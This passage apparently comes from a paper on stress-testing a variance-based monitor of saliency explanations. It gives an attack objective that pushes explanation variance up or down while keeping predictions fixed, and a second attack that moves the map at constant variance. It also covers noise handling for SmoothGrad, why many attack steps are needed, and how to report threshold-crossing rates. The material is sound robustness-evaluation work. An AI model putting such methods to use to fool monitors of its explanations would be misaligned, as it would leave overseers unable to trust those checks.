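$$\pm V\big(\varphi_s(x + \delta)\big) + \gamma\,\|p(x + \delta) - p(x)\|_2^2$$

once with each sign. A second attack should hold the variance constant and move the map, which tests whether the summary would miss a false explanation. With SmoothGrad, the attacker should average over fresh noise at every step, or use the same noise as the defender if it is predictable.

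The number of attack steps matters more than in ordinary adversarial testing. Hahnemann and colleagues found that the attack's effect on labels levelled off quickly, but that its effect on maps took at least 200 steps to level off. A test with only seven steps, the number they used for ordinary adversarial training, could make a weak defence look strong.

Users should report the share of inputs that the attack pushes across the monitor's threshold, alongside the share that random noise of the same size pushes across. They should report attacks that preserve the probabilities separately from attacks that preserve only the label.
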